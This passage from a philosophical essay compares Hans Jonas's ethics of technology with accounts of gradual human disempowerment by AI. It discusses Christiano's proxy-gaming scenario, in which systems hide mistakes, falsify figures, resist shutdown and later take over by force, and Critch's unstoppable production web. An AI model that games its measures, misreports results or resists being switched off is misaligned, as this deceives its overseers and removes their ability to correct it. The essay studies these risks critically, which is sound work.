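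The result changes if AI also makes the country very rich. Suppose total revenue grows tenfold, to 1,000 billion, and labour supplies 5% of that, or 50 billion. Neglect would then lose the government 12.5 billion and still save it 10 billion, for a net loss of 2.5 billion. But that is only 0.25% of the budget. The government could easily afford to treat its citizens well, and would hardly notice the loss if it stopped.

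The example leaves out votes, unrest and conscience. A commentator in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial, and this doubt has some merit. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. The calculation shows that the state has lost one reason to serve people, but it stops serving them only if the other reasons disappear too.

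### Why people might not stop it

People routinely use their influence in one domain to correct problems in another. They can ask the state to regulate firms that pollute, and when a government abuses its power, newspapers can expose it and workers can strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of correction fails if people's influence declines in all three domains together. This is their main explanation for why people would not notice the problem and stop it.

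*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives the simple example of people who earn less and so pay for fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities. In the invented country, the newspaper that used to analyse the budget closes after its readers lose their jobs. Parliament then debates whether data centres should have priority when electricity is short. The companies submit excellent AI-written studies in favour, and the few members who object have nobody to check the figures. The law passes and household bills go up. The first economic loss has led to a cultural loss, then a political one, and then another economic one, which leaves people with still less money for newspapers.

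Moving power from one domain to another may not help. If the government nationalised the AI companies to protect the public, people would depend less on shareholders and more on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

The early stages also do not feel like a loss. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its competitors, politicians use AI advisers to win elections, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. People realize only afterwards that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people. The process would be easiest to stop at the beginning, when almost everyone involved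 is pleased with it.

Several readers of the paper thought that aligned AI would itself solve the problem. If AI systems are capable and honest, people can ask them whether they are losing influence and what to do about it. The authors gave three answers in the online discussion:

- A warning does not remove the competition. A firm may know perfectly well where the race is leading and still go bankrupt if it leaves the race alone. Whether people can escape depends on how much it costs them to coordinate.
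- Institutions, more than individuals, develop and deploy AI. A ministry's system will serve the ministry, and may refuse to help a citizen who wants to reform it.
- Human deliberation takes time. A company whose managers consider advice for a week competes with companies whose AI systems simulate the whole meeting in seconds.

One critic replied that coordination is unnecessary, because shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will reject any arrangement that their advisers say would take it away. This reply has some force, since people with power usually do defend it, but it offers little to people who own no shares and sit on no board. They would have to act together in large numbers. Another participant pointed out that if half of all decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race goes on.

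"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes remedies, from ways of measuring human influence to taxes on AI revenue, but does not suggest that any would be easy.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people's share of influence falls, although they may live much better than before. When it is absolute, they can no longer secure what they need, including food in the extreme case.

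An example with invented numbers shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose people control 90 of the 100 units that an economy spends each year. The economy then grows to 9,000 units, and people control 180. They are twice as rich as before, but they direct only 2% of spending, so their wishes hardly affect what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might happily accept it. Now suppose that AI-run firms compete with people for land and electricity, and the prices of food and electricity rise fivefold. If people spend everything on these goods, their 180 units buy what 36 units used to buy, which is 40% of what they had at the start. They might ask the state to reserve farmland for them, but whether it did so would depend on how much political influence they had left.

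An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term prospects but need not kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues count gradual disempowerment as one because they think people could permanently lose control of their future. In the worst case, humans could die out because nothing in the economy or the state worked to keep them alive.

Not every loss of control would be a catastrophe on this scale. 80,000 Hours mentions that people might flourish in a society run expertly by benevolent AI systems, or might one day decide to leave the future to successors they consider worthy. It worries that people might instead hand over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter condition, counting disempowerment as existential only if it is permanent and no realistic way of restoring human influence remains.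 People who delegate decisions may still be able to take them back, replace the system or reform the institution.

The fifth premise therefore has to support much of the conclusion, and it is hard to test. One objection is that people have often won back influence they had lost to kings, armies and parties. But they did so largely by refusing to work, pay or fight, as the soldiers did in Petrograd. If rulers no longer needed people's labour, money or military service, past recoveries would be a poor guide. This makes an irreversible loss of influence conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, who explores how AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks it possible that AI will bring abundance and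 unprecedented freedom.

### Does being needed protect people?

The first premise has some historical support. Rentier states already get most of their income from selling a natural resource, usually oil, rather than from their citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial precedent. Drago and Laine base their whole argument on the comparison. Their "intelligence curse" is the loss of any incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work. They model it on the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others.

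The idea of a resource curse dates back to at least 1817, when the economist David Ricardo remarked that Spain and Portugal owned Europe's richest sources of gold and silver but were among its poorest countries, as Ross recalls in *Politics of the resource curse*. The relevant mechanism, described in NRGI's *The Resource Curse*, is that citizens who pay taxes are more likely to watch how the government spends them. Where mining and oil companies pay instead, citizens watch less closely, and governments tend to spend too much on official salaries, fuel subsidies and monuments, and too little on health and education.

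Nineteenth-century Peru is a good example of a government that relied little on taxing its people. A reply in the discussion of Drago and Laine's series quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno on the country's sales of guano, bird droppings that farmers abroad used as fertiliser. With this income, the government abolished other taxes, borrowed heavily and put off building a competent administration. Centeno wrote that it could exist "without the remotest contact with the society on which it rested."

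Equatorial Guinea also fits the premise. Drago quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that the president's small circle has kept the oil wealth for itself. Infant mortality was still 109 per thousand births in 2010, above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Eibl and Hertog compare the country with Oman. Each country had had the same autocrat since the 1970s, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from their resources between 1995 and 2014. But Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

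Neither Oman's ruler nor Equatorial Guinea's needed his subjects' taxes, so dependence on taxes cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that their policies reflect the threats they see. Sultan Qaboos took over in 1970, during an armed rebellion in the south of the country. If this explanation is right, he needed his people's consent, and Oman is consistent with the premise after all. It would also mean that a ruler with a reliable automated army could safely be less generous than Qaboos was.

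Other exceptions are harder to explain in this way. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds that resource-rich countries have grown more slowly on average, but stresses how much they vary, contrasting the failures of Nigeria and Venezuela with the successes of Norway and Botswana. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the oil revenue. A critic of Drago and Laine's series warned that Norway and the Congo differ in too many respects for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Even so, Norway is some evidence that explicit influence can last for decades after the state has found another source of income.

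Drago sees two important differences between oil and AI. Oil states have a reason to educate their people, because the oil will run out or the world will stop buying it, but nobody expects to run out of AI. Oil also replaces only a government's income, whereas AI could replace workers.

The premise is harder to defend for people who have no economic power at all. In 1975 the US Congress required public schools to educate disabled children, including many whom the state did not need because they would never hold a job or serve in the army. Their parents had campaigned and gone to court for them, and many legislators evidently thought it was right. Plantation owners, by contrast, needed enslaved people's labour more than almost any modern employer needs its staff, yet treated them with extreme cruelty, because the enslaved could not leave or refuse without risking their lives.

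Being needed is therefore neither enough to protect people nor always necessary. People seem to be protected when they can withhold something, or when others who can are willing to act for them. This narrower version of the premise still supports the argument, because AI would weaken the parents' bargaining power along with everyone else's. Disabled children's schooling would then depend on the moral convictions of whoever controlled the state and its AI systems. Those convictions might be enough, but we can't learn this from the resource-rich states, since all of them still needed human soldiers, officials and doctors.

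## Other accounts of AI harm with no single failure

Kulveit and colleagues trace the loss of human influence to institutions that no longer need people. Other writers describe different ways AI could do catastrophic harm without any one system or person causing it. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch start, respectively, from goals that are easy to measure and from competition between automated firms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes many smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses under a shock. These accounts differ in how much has to go wrong first, and therefore in whether the harm comes from technological success.

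### Goals that can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) separates goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reducing reported crime, for instance, is easier to measure than preventing crime. In another example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good.

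People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that AI will widen this gap, because developers train it by trial and error and can test an enormous number of strategies against any goal that yields a quick score. People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. For example, a police force might train a system to reduce complaints from the public. At first the system does this by sending officers where residents need them. Once it runs out of honest improvements, it can reduce complaints further only by hiding the force's mistakes or making it unpleasant to complain. Christiano expects something similar to happen to investors, who may own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers merely convince them that they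 have had an effect.

For a while, people can notice such problems and choose better measures. The police force could add a yearly survey of residents, and later forbid the system to contact anyone who takes part. But eventually the systems become too complex for people to see how they get their results. People then need other AI systems to do the checking, and developers have to train those on something measurable too. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, since they are in fact getting richer for a time. A country that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

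Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people could not simply reverse the process, and lists five obstacles. In the police example, they would look like this:

- A chief who gives up the system alone will report worse figures and may lose the job.
- Companies that profit from such systems lobby against reform.
- Critics have little to point to, because every official figure is improving.
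- After some years, the force has no officers left who could do the work without AI.
- The systems may themselves resist attempts to switch them off, because that would worsen their scores.

Clarke's most useful precedent is CompStat, a system without advanced AI that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures influence officers' promotion and pay. Clarke reports that cities at first became much safer, but that officers then began to under-report and misreport crimes. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it had fallen by about 40%. This case partly counts against Christiano, because crime still fell a good deal and people found out about the false figures. Clarke thinks people would find it harder to catch an AI system falsifying figures, because it is harder to interpret than a police department.

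One could test Christiano's account by comparing official crime figures with independent ones, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. The account would look much weaker if the two stayed close as police forces handed more decisions to AI, or if people usually fixed the official measures soon after a gap appeared.

Christiano's account also assumes a technical failure, since he describes what he expects if developers do not manage to build aligned AI. In the example, the police wanted safety, but their training method produced a system that pursues fewer complaints. Clarke suspects that the same decline could happen with aligned AI but does not develop the argument. It could happen, for example, if a police chief wants good figures more than safe streets. A system that delivers those figures would be aligned with the chief, and the fault would lie with the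 city that rewards the chief for them.

It is also unclear how long the slow decline would last. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that it would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the problem, and people who could no longer do so would soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that AI systems would take over by force shortly afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought it was people's last chance to change course. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Once the employees did almost everything in the world, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to fire them.

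### Firms that trade with one another

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story that begins with software for managers. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities find that they can do business fastest with one another. Within a few years, most of these automated companies have replaced all their workers, on generous terms, and together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network a production web.

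Customers get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing any harm. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everybody is sure that something is wrong, people depend on the production web for their basic needs and cannot shut it down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen until people can no longer survive.

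Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or decline. A much faster version takes little more than a year. People lose control in all of them, whichever job or company is automated first, because competition rewards whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step.

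Critch gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Somebody who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch thinks that correcting or closing a single AI company could similarly fail because its rivals would carry on. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each AI system safer.

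### Two firms and human review

Competition can trap firms even when their AI does exactly what they want. In an invented example, two insurers use aligned AI agents to write contracts, which employees review before they go out. Each firm earns 8 million crowns a year before paying 2 million for review. A firm that drops review saves the 2 million and, if its rival keeps review, also takes 3 million of the rival's business by answering customers faster.

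But each firm that drops review also costs both firms 2 million. The contracts contain no mistakes, but customers who cannot find anyone to explain them grow wary of insurance in general and buy less of it. The firms' yearly profits, in millions and with firm A's first, are then:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A drops review** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

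If B keeps review, A earns 9 million by dropping it and 6 million by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 4 million by dropping it too and only 1 million by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 4 million each, although each would have earned 6 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

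Whatever its rival does, a firm gains 3 million by dropping review. It saves 2 million in costs and wins 3 million of business, or avoids losing it, but loses 2 million through customers' wariness. A fine of more than 3 million would therefore remove the problem. Suppose the fine were 4 million. If B kept review, A would earn 6 million by keeping it and 5 million by dropping it. If B dropped review, A would earn 1 million by keeping it and nothing by dropping it. A fine of 1 million would be useless, because both firms would still drop review and would earn only 3 million each. Better technology could also help, because if review became free and instant, dropping it would bring no savings or extra business, and a firm would lose 2 million through customers' wariness.

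The firms might even keep review without a regulator, since they face the same choice every year. A firm that drops review gains 3 million in the first year, but if its rival responds by dropping review too, it then earns 2 million less in every later year than if both had kept it. Two patient firms could well decide to keep review for this reason. That would be harder with two hundred firms, because they could not easily tell who had dropped it.

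The two firms have no reason to agree to keep review if the harm falls entirely on other people. Suppose customers suffer from contracts they do not understand but go on buying them. The firms then earn 8 million each if both drop review and 6 million each if both keep it. In most of Critch's story, the companies likewise prosper while the damage to everyone else builds up.

Clarke gives a historical example of a similar trap. In nineteenth-century New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. A tribe that refused to trade risked destruction by neighbours who had guns, but the sales let in more settlers and gradually weakened the influence of the Māori as a whole. The precedent is imperfect because the British later also broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get it.

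### What the production web leaves unexplained

The example shows how firms could lose human review, but it doesn't explain why people would die, as they do in Critch's story. Competition explains why companies would produce as cheaply as they can, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching their owners. An AI system that faithfully served a company's shareholders would presumably notice that they were running out of food and water and spend the company's profits on providing both.

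Part of the explanation may be that the systems in the story are not fully aligned. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which developers trained to produce good business practices. That sounds much like Christiano's problem with proxies. But the story could also begin with well-aligned systems. Each board might tell its system to act faster and consult the board less often because all the other boards are doing the same, even though it knows the decisions will suit it slightly less well. After enough of these steps, the systems would be pursuing something no board had wanted.

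How far this goes depends on how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its human owners. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, this one will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, so it falls behind but is still very large. However, the calculation assumes that property is secure, and a rival that could seize the company's land would not need to outgrow it.

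Critch acknowledges that competition has also raised standards, in races to the top, and that it works differently in different industries. His account would be much weaker if companies that kept people in charge held on to their customers as AI improved, or if countries with strict rules stayed as rich as those with lax ones.

### Many small harms and one shock

The companies in Critch's story can make people richer until quite late, but in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), life gets visibly worse long before the end. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms together weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. She compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

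Her main scenario is set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

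An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks had been making small errors, and these now become serious. Countries are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

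A society with sound banks and trusted authorities could probably get through the same blackout. The harm comes from the way the earlier losses combine, so Kasirzadeh's scenario has both a slow decline and a sudden break. The second part of Christiano's essay ends similarly, with automated systems failing one after another during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. In his version, people cannot recover because they are left with powerful AI systems that seek influence for themselves, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario does not require such systems.

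This account depends on a great deal of misuse and malfunction. Criminals attack power grids, private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and governments spy on their citizens. Only the economic part comes close to harm from success, since workers lose their jobs to AI that does the work well.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a global shock would be irreversible.

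*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, for example, and voters who resent surveillance may elect a government that restricts it. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but she assumes that society as a whole becomes steadily more fragile, which is the point in dispute.

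Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, arguing that complexity is an advantage because it shows people which connections to monitor. But it also makes her hypothesis harder to refute, since almost any run of bad news fits it until somebody specifies the threshold. She calls for simulations and for research into early warning signs. A simpler check would be to compare how quickly societies recover from shocks of similar size, such as large power cuts or cyberattacks, over a number of years. If they recovered as quickly as before even as they used more AI, that would count against her hypothesis.

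### How much has to fail

Harm that nobody can trace to a single failure may still depend on many failures. Kasirzadeh's scenario, for instance, has no single culprit but involves many failures. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats two questions separately: whether AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want, and whether anyone can trace the harm to a single agent.

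| Account | Main cause of harm | Does any part misbehave? | How it ends | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | AI pursues measurable proxies | Yes, training captures the wrong goal | Slow decline, perhaps with a takeover soon after | Official figures keep matching independent ones |
| Critch | Automated firms compete | Not in the two-firm trap, but probably in the full story | Gradual loss of control, then extinction | Firms and countries that keep people in charge stay competitive |
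| Kasirzadeh | Several harms weaken society together | Yes, criminals, governments and faulty systems | Slow decline, then sudden collapse | Societies recover from shocks as quickly as before |

A failure can also combine with the pressures around it to cause harm, as in the Uber crash. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system detects one. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable systems would have made the war less likely, but so would a relationship not based on such threats.

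Imagining each account without its failures shows how much it depends on them. If the police in Christiano's case had a system that really pursued safety, it would have no reason to hide crimes, and most of the problem would disappear unless the city itself wanted false figures. If nobody misused AI in Kasirzadeh's scenario and no system malfunctioned, there would be no cyberattack and much less distrust. Mass unemployment and extreme inequality would remain, and society might still be too weak to recover from an ordinary disaster such as a pandemic, though this is much less certain.

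Critch's account remains the most plausible of these if AI is perfectly aligned. Competition could still force firms to give up human review, as it did the two insurers. But the firms' owners would still receive the profits and could buy food with them, so people might lose control of the economy without dying out.

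## Where Jonas and the AI accounts agree and differ

People who had lost control of the economy but still received its profits would be much like Jonas's "captive beneficiaries", who gain from a technology and cannot easily stop using it. Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss Jonas, but refer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. The similarities between the arguments are not evidence that Jonas influenced the AI accounts.

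### What the accounts share

Neither Jonas's argument nor the AI accounts require anyone to intend the outcome. For Jonas, "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed" mattered. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through many small shifts, as individuals and institutions follow their immediate incentives. Chin also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with several agents contributing and no single defining event.

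The effects accumulate in different ways, though. Fertiliser builds up in a lake whether or not anybody notices. AI use grows partly because people expect it to, as when students avoid a profession they think AI will take over. Such expectations can reverse within a year or two, while a polluted lake may take decades to clear.

Both arguments also describe people who take part willingly. Jonas's patients want longer lives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from others, and that AI companions can easily supply them. The parallel is weaker for work, because an analyst whom a firm dismisses has not chosen to take part, even if goods become cheaper. Dismissed workers can also vote, unlike the unborn people who would bear much of the harm Jonas feared, so AI would probably meet earlier and louder resistance than most of the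 technologies he had in mind.

Jonas thought elected governments would neglect future generations because they answer only to present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, living people could come to share part of this weakness, because they could still complain but would have little left to withhold from their governments.

In both accounts, people come to depend on technology. Jonas thought they would find it very hard to give up a technology once they had built their lives around it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they need a lawyer to deal with a court. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Jonas held a similar view, although in his 1973 essay he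 puts more weight on reward and pride than on competition.

No single step has to look wrong, either. Jonas observed that the beginnings mostly seem innocent because they are small. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society can drift away from its members' interests while each AI system does exactly what its own users ask. Not every AI account shares this feature. Kasirzadeh's scenario is full of crimes and malfunctions, although *Why do we need social singularity?* groups her with Kulveit and colleagues because both assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. Christiano's scenario depends on a training method that captures the wrong goal. Jonas's argument is closest to that of Kulveit and colleagues, and to Critch's story of firms that trade with one another.

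### Damage to nature and damage to influence

Jonas wrote in 1973 that people had become responsible for the whole biosphere, which he thought was a far larger responsibility than any they had had before. He also considered whether nature has a moral claim on people for its own sake. The AI writers rarely discuss nature. In Critch's scenario, companies use up the drinking water and oxygen, which matters because people need both.

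This is partly a difference of emphasis. Later in the same essay, Jonas discussed technologies that people apply to themselves, such as life extension, behaviour control and genetic design, and called them potentially the most ominous of all.

The difference matters more when people try to repair the damage. A country that has polluted its rivers can still pass a clean-water law, but citizens who have lost their influence over parliament would need that same influence to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose their usual means of correcting mistakes. In Jonas's terms, people would be losing what third-degree power they have, the collective ability to limit a technology before it causes a catastrophe. Jonas called for this power because he thought people had too little of it.

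In this respect the AI argument is more worrying than Jonas's argument about nature, because gradual disempowerment threatens the remedy he was counting on. The AI argument is also harder to check: a chemist can measure the nitrate in a river, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that we have no outside reference point for judging how well many institutions serve people.

### Technology that still needs people

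Jonas described technology that multiplies what people can do and also keeps them busy maintaining it. They are trapped, but they are also indispensable.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can also replace people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sums to do, and AI systems can increasingly do both. They note that workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Over that period, tractors, assembly lines and computers therefore changed people's work without making workers unnecessary overall.

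Suppose a dry region gets its water from canals. If human engineers maintain them, the region depends on the canals and the canals depend on the engineers, who can go on strike or refuse to cut off a village. If AI-controlled machines do the maintenance, the region depends on the canals as much as before, but people are no longer required to keep the canals running.

Jonas mostly feared that human action had become too powerful, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will stop making a difference. Both can still recommend restraint, because people who decide not to hand a task over to AI limit their technology and keep their influence.

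Jonas also objected to technology replacing human action, as when a drug takes the place of a teacher's appeal to a pupil. But he saw this mainly as a loss of dignity, while Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people will lose bargaining power.

AI can support people as well as replace them. A radiologist who reads scans with AI may find more tumours. If the hospital then asks her to sign 300 reports a day, she no longer has time to look at the scans, and the AI has replaced her judgement even though she still has her job. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful support from harmful displacement as an open research question.

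### Human worth and human wants

Jonas held that humanity ought to continue "regardless of the distribution of happiness or unhappiness", even if there were always more unhappiness than happiness, and more immorality than morality. In a passage from his later book that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, he says people are responsible first for the possibility of responsibility existing in the world. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies human wants, and expressly leave aside whether it is ethical or just.

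If everybody freely decided not to have children, and AI systems looked after the last generation kindly until it died, the institutions would have been aligned to the end, because people would have got what they wanted. Jonas would still have thought that people had failed in their first duty.

Appealing to what people want is also difficult because today's decisions affect who will exist. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (Moreta Reyes, 2025) combines Jonas's ethics with the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called this the non-identity problem. Suppose a government hands the state over to AI, and 200 years later its citizens have no influence. Under a different policy, other couples would have met and other children would have been born. The powerless citizens cannot say that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Parfit's solution was to compare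 whole outcomes instead of asking what happens to particular people. Jonas's duty also avoids the problem, because it is not owed to any particular future person.

Besides what people want, Kulveit and colleagues write about lost human potential, which can matter even if nobody misses it. They acknowledge that culture largely shapes what people want, but think one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. Governments with very different moral views can accept an argument based on what people want, but it works less well if the technology changes those wants.

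### Three levels of success

Whether "success" is the right word depends on whose success it is. A device succeeds if it does its task, and its user succeeds by getting what they want from it. A society succeeds if it gets a result that its members would endorse, meaning that they would accept it if they understood the consequences and had a real choice. Some of the earlier cases look like this:

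| Case | Does the device do its task? | Does the user get what they want? | Would society endorse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment that slows ageing | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if there are hardly any children |
| Fertiliser | Yes | Yes | Only in part, since everyone eats but nobody can stop polluting the rivers |
| Two insurers' AI agents | Yes | In part, since contracts go out faster but both firms earn less | No |
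| Police system that hides complaints | Yes, complaints fall | No, the police wanted safety | No |
| Self-driving Uber car | No | No | No |

The success thesis concerns cases like the first two, in which the device works and satisfies its user, but society may still end up with something it would reject. The insurers are a borderline case. Each firm gets the fast contracts it asked for, but both would have been better off if neither had dropped human review. The thesis does not cover the police system, because that system fails its user.

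Jonas's phrase about the "magnitude" of success fits this reading, because he meant greater output and a larger population, not a good overall result. "Catastrophe through success" is therefore a reasonable name, as long as readers understand that society has failed.

Devices that work and give their users what they want often benefit society too. The smallpox vaccine worked, people wanted protection, and the disease was gone by 1980. A critic could object that the thesis is now true by definition, because if "success" refers only to devices and their users, and "catastrophe" only to society, any disaster without a breakdown or a villain seems to count as a catastrophe through success. But whether a particular technology turns out like the vaccine or worse is still a matter of fact.

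The thesis also makes a causal claim, which one can test by asking whether there would have been less harm if the device had worked less well. If the insurers' AI agents had made mistakes in half the contracts, the firms would have had to keep human review. If the treatment for ageing had added only a few months to people's lives, the population would have changed little. By contrast, a better self-driving system might have prevented the Uber crash. An earthquake in a city full of working telephones also involves no breakdown and no villain, but it is not a catastrophe through success, because worse telephones would not have saved anyone. The test is not enough on its own, because the police system passes it too: a less effective system would have hidden fewer complaints. One therefore also has to ask whether the user got what they wanted.

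The objection has some force against the word "endorse", because someone who dislikes a technology can always say that society would reject the result if it understood. To avoid this, people would have to decide in advance what counts as failure. For instance, they might say that voters must still be able to overrule the state's AI systems within a year, and then check whether they can.

People can also lose influence to AI that works badly. Chin leaves open how well AI performs when people gradually lose control. A benefits office might replace its staff with a cheap chatbot that gives poor answers. Claimants would then get worse service and lose the officials who could make exceptions for them. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore covers some cases that Jonas's success thesis does not.

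### Safe, rich and powerless

Suppose everybody in some future country has a comfortable home, good medical care and plenty of free time. Crime is rare. AI systems decide what the country builds, which laws it passes and how it deals with its neighbours. The citizens vote every four years, but the result changes nothing important. Few of them mind, and nobody has deceived or drugged them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe something similar when they discuss relative disempowerment, but they are more certain that it would be bad in the economy than in culture. They write that losing the ability to direct resources towards ends of our own would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if our quality of life did not fall. They compare the possible future of human culture with the situation today of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing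 although they have little influence in the modern states around them. A similar outcome for humanity, they write, is "not obviously bad in and of itself", although people would find it harder to keep harmful ideas in check.

Under their definition of alignment, the country's institutions are aligned if the citizens have what they want, so it is not obvious where the catastrophe lies. One answer is that the citizens are not secure, because they could do nothing if the systems began to treat them worse. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme version of this position to cattle that an industrial farm feeds and houses. This insecurity is a strong reason not to take the risk. But if the systems always treated the citizens well, the objection would have to rest on lost potential. That would bring Kulveit and colleagues closer to Jonas, because they would be judging the citizens' lives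 by something other than what the citizens want.

Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper. On their view, a country whose citizens could still replace the AI systems with a few years of effort would not have suffered such a catastrophe.

Jonas asked for the permanence of "genuine human life", and it is harder to say whether these citizens have it. He was suspicious of contentment that doctors produce by stimulating the brain, because it is unrelated to anything a person has achieved or lived through. Kulveit and colleagues imagine something similar in a much bleaker future, where necessities are scarce but virtual entertainment and drugs that make people feel good are plentiful. The contentment of citizens in the invented country is different, since it may come from having healthy children and friends nearby.

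The citizens also still have some responsibility. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas had two models of responsibility, the parent and the statesman. The citizens can be parents, but none can be a statesman in any serious sense. If AI systems also brought up the children, people would have little left to be responsible for.

Jonas would probably have considered the country badly damaged, because he warned about societies that become easier to manage as their members lose autonomy. But he would have had reason to think extinction worse, because the citizens could still take responsibility if they had the chance. That reason would not apply if somebody had altered the citizens so that they could no longer take responsibility. De Oliveira (2025) explains in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* that Jonas thought biotechnology in particular threatened the image of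 the human being, and that people were trying to improve humanity without such an image to guide them. For Jonas the worst loss would be in people themselves, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's position in their institutions.

Like the citizens of the invented country, most people in history had almost no say in how their country was run, and medieval peasants clearly still lived genuine human lives. But the peasants had some power over their own fields and households, and they could revolt, as they did in England in 1381. The decisions they could not make were also made by other people, while in the invented country no human makes them. If this is a catastrophe, it is one for humanity as a group, and an individual citizen might still live better than almost anyone in the past.

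### Anders, Winner and the use of Jonas in writing on AI

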